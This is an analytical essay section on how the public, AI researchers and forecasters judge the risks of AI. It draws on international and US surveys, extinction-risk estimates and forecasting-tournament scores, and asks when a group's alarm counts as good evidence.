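People outside the United States are often more cheerful about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup study. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that about as many people said AI made them excited as said it made them nervous, and many said both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and those in Europe and North America more nervous.

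This resembles the pattern in Pew's 2024 survey about children's financial prospects. The table shows each region's median share of people who expected children to be worse off than their parents, calculated from the country figures in Wike and colleagues.

| Region | Countries in Pew's survey | Children will be worse off | Mood about AI in Ipsos's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 10 | 43% | More excited |
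| Latin America | 6 | 44% | More excited |
| Europe | 10 | 71% | More nervous |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 76% | More nervous |

Individual countries at the two ends of Ipsos's ranking follow the same pattern. In its 2024 survey, 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% of Canadians, 39% of Americans and 36% of the Dutch. The share expecting children to be worse off was 22% in Indonesia and 43% in Thailand, compared with 78% in Canada, 74% in the US and 69% in the Netherlands. Picking countries from the extremes makes the relationship look stronger than it is, and Japan doesn't fit it at all. Almost as many Japanese as Australians expect children to be worse off (77% and 79%), but in 2023 only 23% of Japanese told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, compared with 69% of Australians.

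Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers an earlier survey of 30 countries, also links excitement about AI to a country's economic outlook. A general mood could produce both the excitement and the outlook. Wike and colleagues found that people who were dissatisfied with the economy or with how democracy was working were also gloomier about children's future. But richer countries differ from poorer ones in many ways besides mood. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports that Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users. People there may have more office jobs to lose, so some of the extra fear could reflect a real difference in risk.

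That explanation can't apply to extinction, which would be as bad for Indonesians as for Canadians. If alarm in Canada is evidence that AI threatens everyone, then calm in Indonesia is evidence against that, since nobody has shown that Canadians are better judges of the risk.

In the United States, fear of AI has not followed the economic mood. The table shows Pew Research Center results alongside yearly averages of the Michigan index, calculated from its quarterly figures.

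| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | More excited than concerned | Michigan index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 59 |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 65 |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 73 |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 58 |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 52 |

Americans' concern about AI jumped by 14 points in 2023, while consumer sentiment was improving. Concern then hardly moved as sentiment rose further and then collapsed. General pessimism may explain some of the differences between countries, but it doesn't explain why Americans became worried when they did. A better explanation is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the public warnings by AI researchers that followed.

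Party politics has some influence too. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, at a time when a Republican president opposed slowing it down. But this gap is much smaller than the partisan gap in consumer sentiment, and a majority of Republicans disagreed with the president.

### Alarm among AI researchers

AI researchers know more than the public about how the technology works, but they disagree widely about its dangers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

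Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey's questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. Another worry is that unconcerned researchers gave up partway through. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that few people dropped out. Even if the least concerned 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the second extinction question, the median would still be 5%. Half of the respondents also received questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality, so the survey was not only about existential threats. The reply answers the worry about dropouts well, but it doesn't address the roughly 85% of invited researchers who never responded.

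Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a Harvard event on existential risk put a similar question to their audience, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the answer was probably so high mainly because worried people choose to attend such events.

Researchers look calmer about AI when surveys ask them open-ended questions. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named an existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, since someone can hold that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, which is already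 here.

Experts worry about different AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%, so even the leading concern was only about twice as popular as chance would make it. These experts agree that AI is risky much more than they agree on why, so each specific warning has less support than the general alarm suggests.

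### How well forecasters predicted AI

Calm among specialists would be more reassuring if they had a good record of predicting AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The superforecasters were much calmer about AI, with a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among the AI experts.

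The institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
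| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the calmer group by more. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are not four separate failures. Forecasters have also overestimated some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

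These forecasters underestimated the pace of AI, but that doesn't prove AI is harmful, because how fast a technology improves doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Their mistake matters only to the extent that they were calm because they expected slow progress.

The institute's 2026 survey gives an idea of how much that could be. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median estimate for the period to 2100 was 2%. If it progresses rapidly, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimate was 10%. Treat these as the only two possibilities, and suppose that a forecaster had given rapid progress a 10% chance but now gives it 50%. The risk of catastrophe then rises from

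0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

The risk roughly doubles, but only if the experts' 2% and 10% are about right, and nobody has been able to test those figures.

The tournament results are of little help in deciding whom to trust about such distant risks. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term dangers, so neither the alarmed nor the calm had the better overall record. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Educated members of the public did far worse than the specialists and would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical forecaster's, which is a reason to give more weight to a panel's median than to one famous person, whether alarmed or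 calm.

### What makes a group's alarm more informative

People judge danger better when they experience it directly. Americans, for example, judged crime in their own area better than crime across the country. By the same logic, it makes sense to ask translators whether AI is taking their work and security staff whether it is making attacks more frequent, but neither group has experienced an AI escaping human control.

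Feedback also helps, because people who soon find out that they were wrong can correct themselves, but this requires claims specific enough to check. Some of the experts' forecasts meet that standard, unlike the opinion that "AI is developing too fast". They expect Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progresses slowly, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts will learn something about their judgement when the FBI publishes the figure, though an accurate forecast of cybercrime losses would not show that they are reliable about extinction.

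Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree have different sources and different interests. If insurers, hospital managers and rival governments separately found that AI systems were causing serious accidents, each report would add evidence. A million people who have watched the same interview add very little evidence beyond the interview itself. The bipartisan worry in the United States is somewhat stronger evidence than that, since loyalty to one party can't fully explain it, but Democrats and Republicans still hear many of the same warnings from the same companies.

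Finally, a recent change in a group's mood is more informative than a constant level, as was true of newspapers' tone. Americans' concern about AI has been flat in Pew's surveys since 2023, so the latest reading adds almost nothing to the 2023 one. But Gallup found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, who became more sceptical about its effect on jobs. Young people looking for their first job would be among the first to notice if employers had stopped hiring beginners. Their alarm is partly based on experience, and it is specific enough for economists to check against hiring records.
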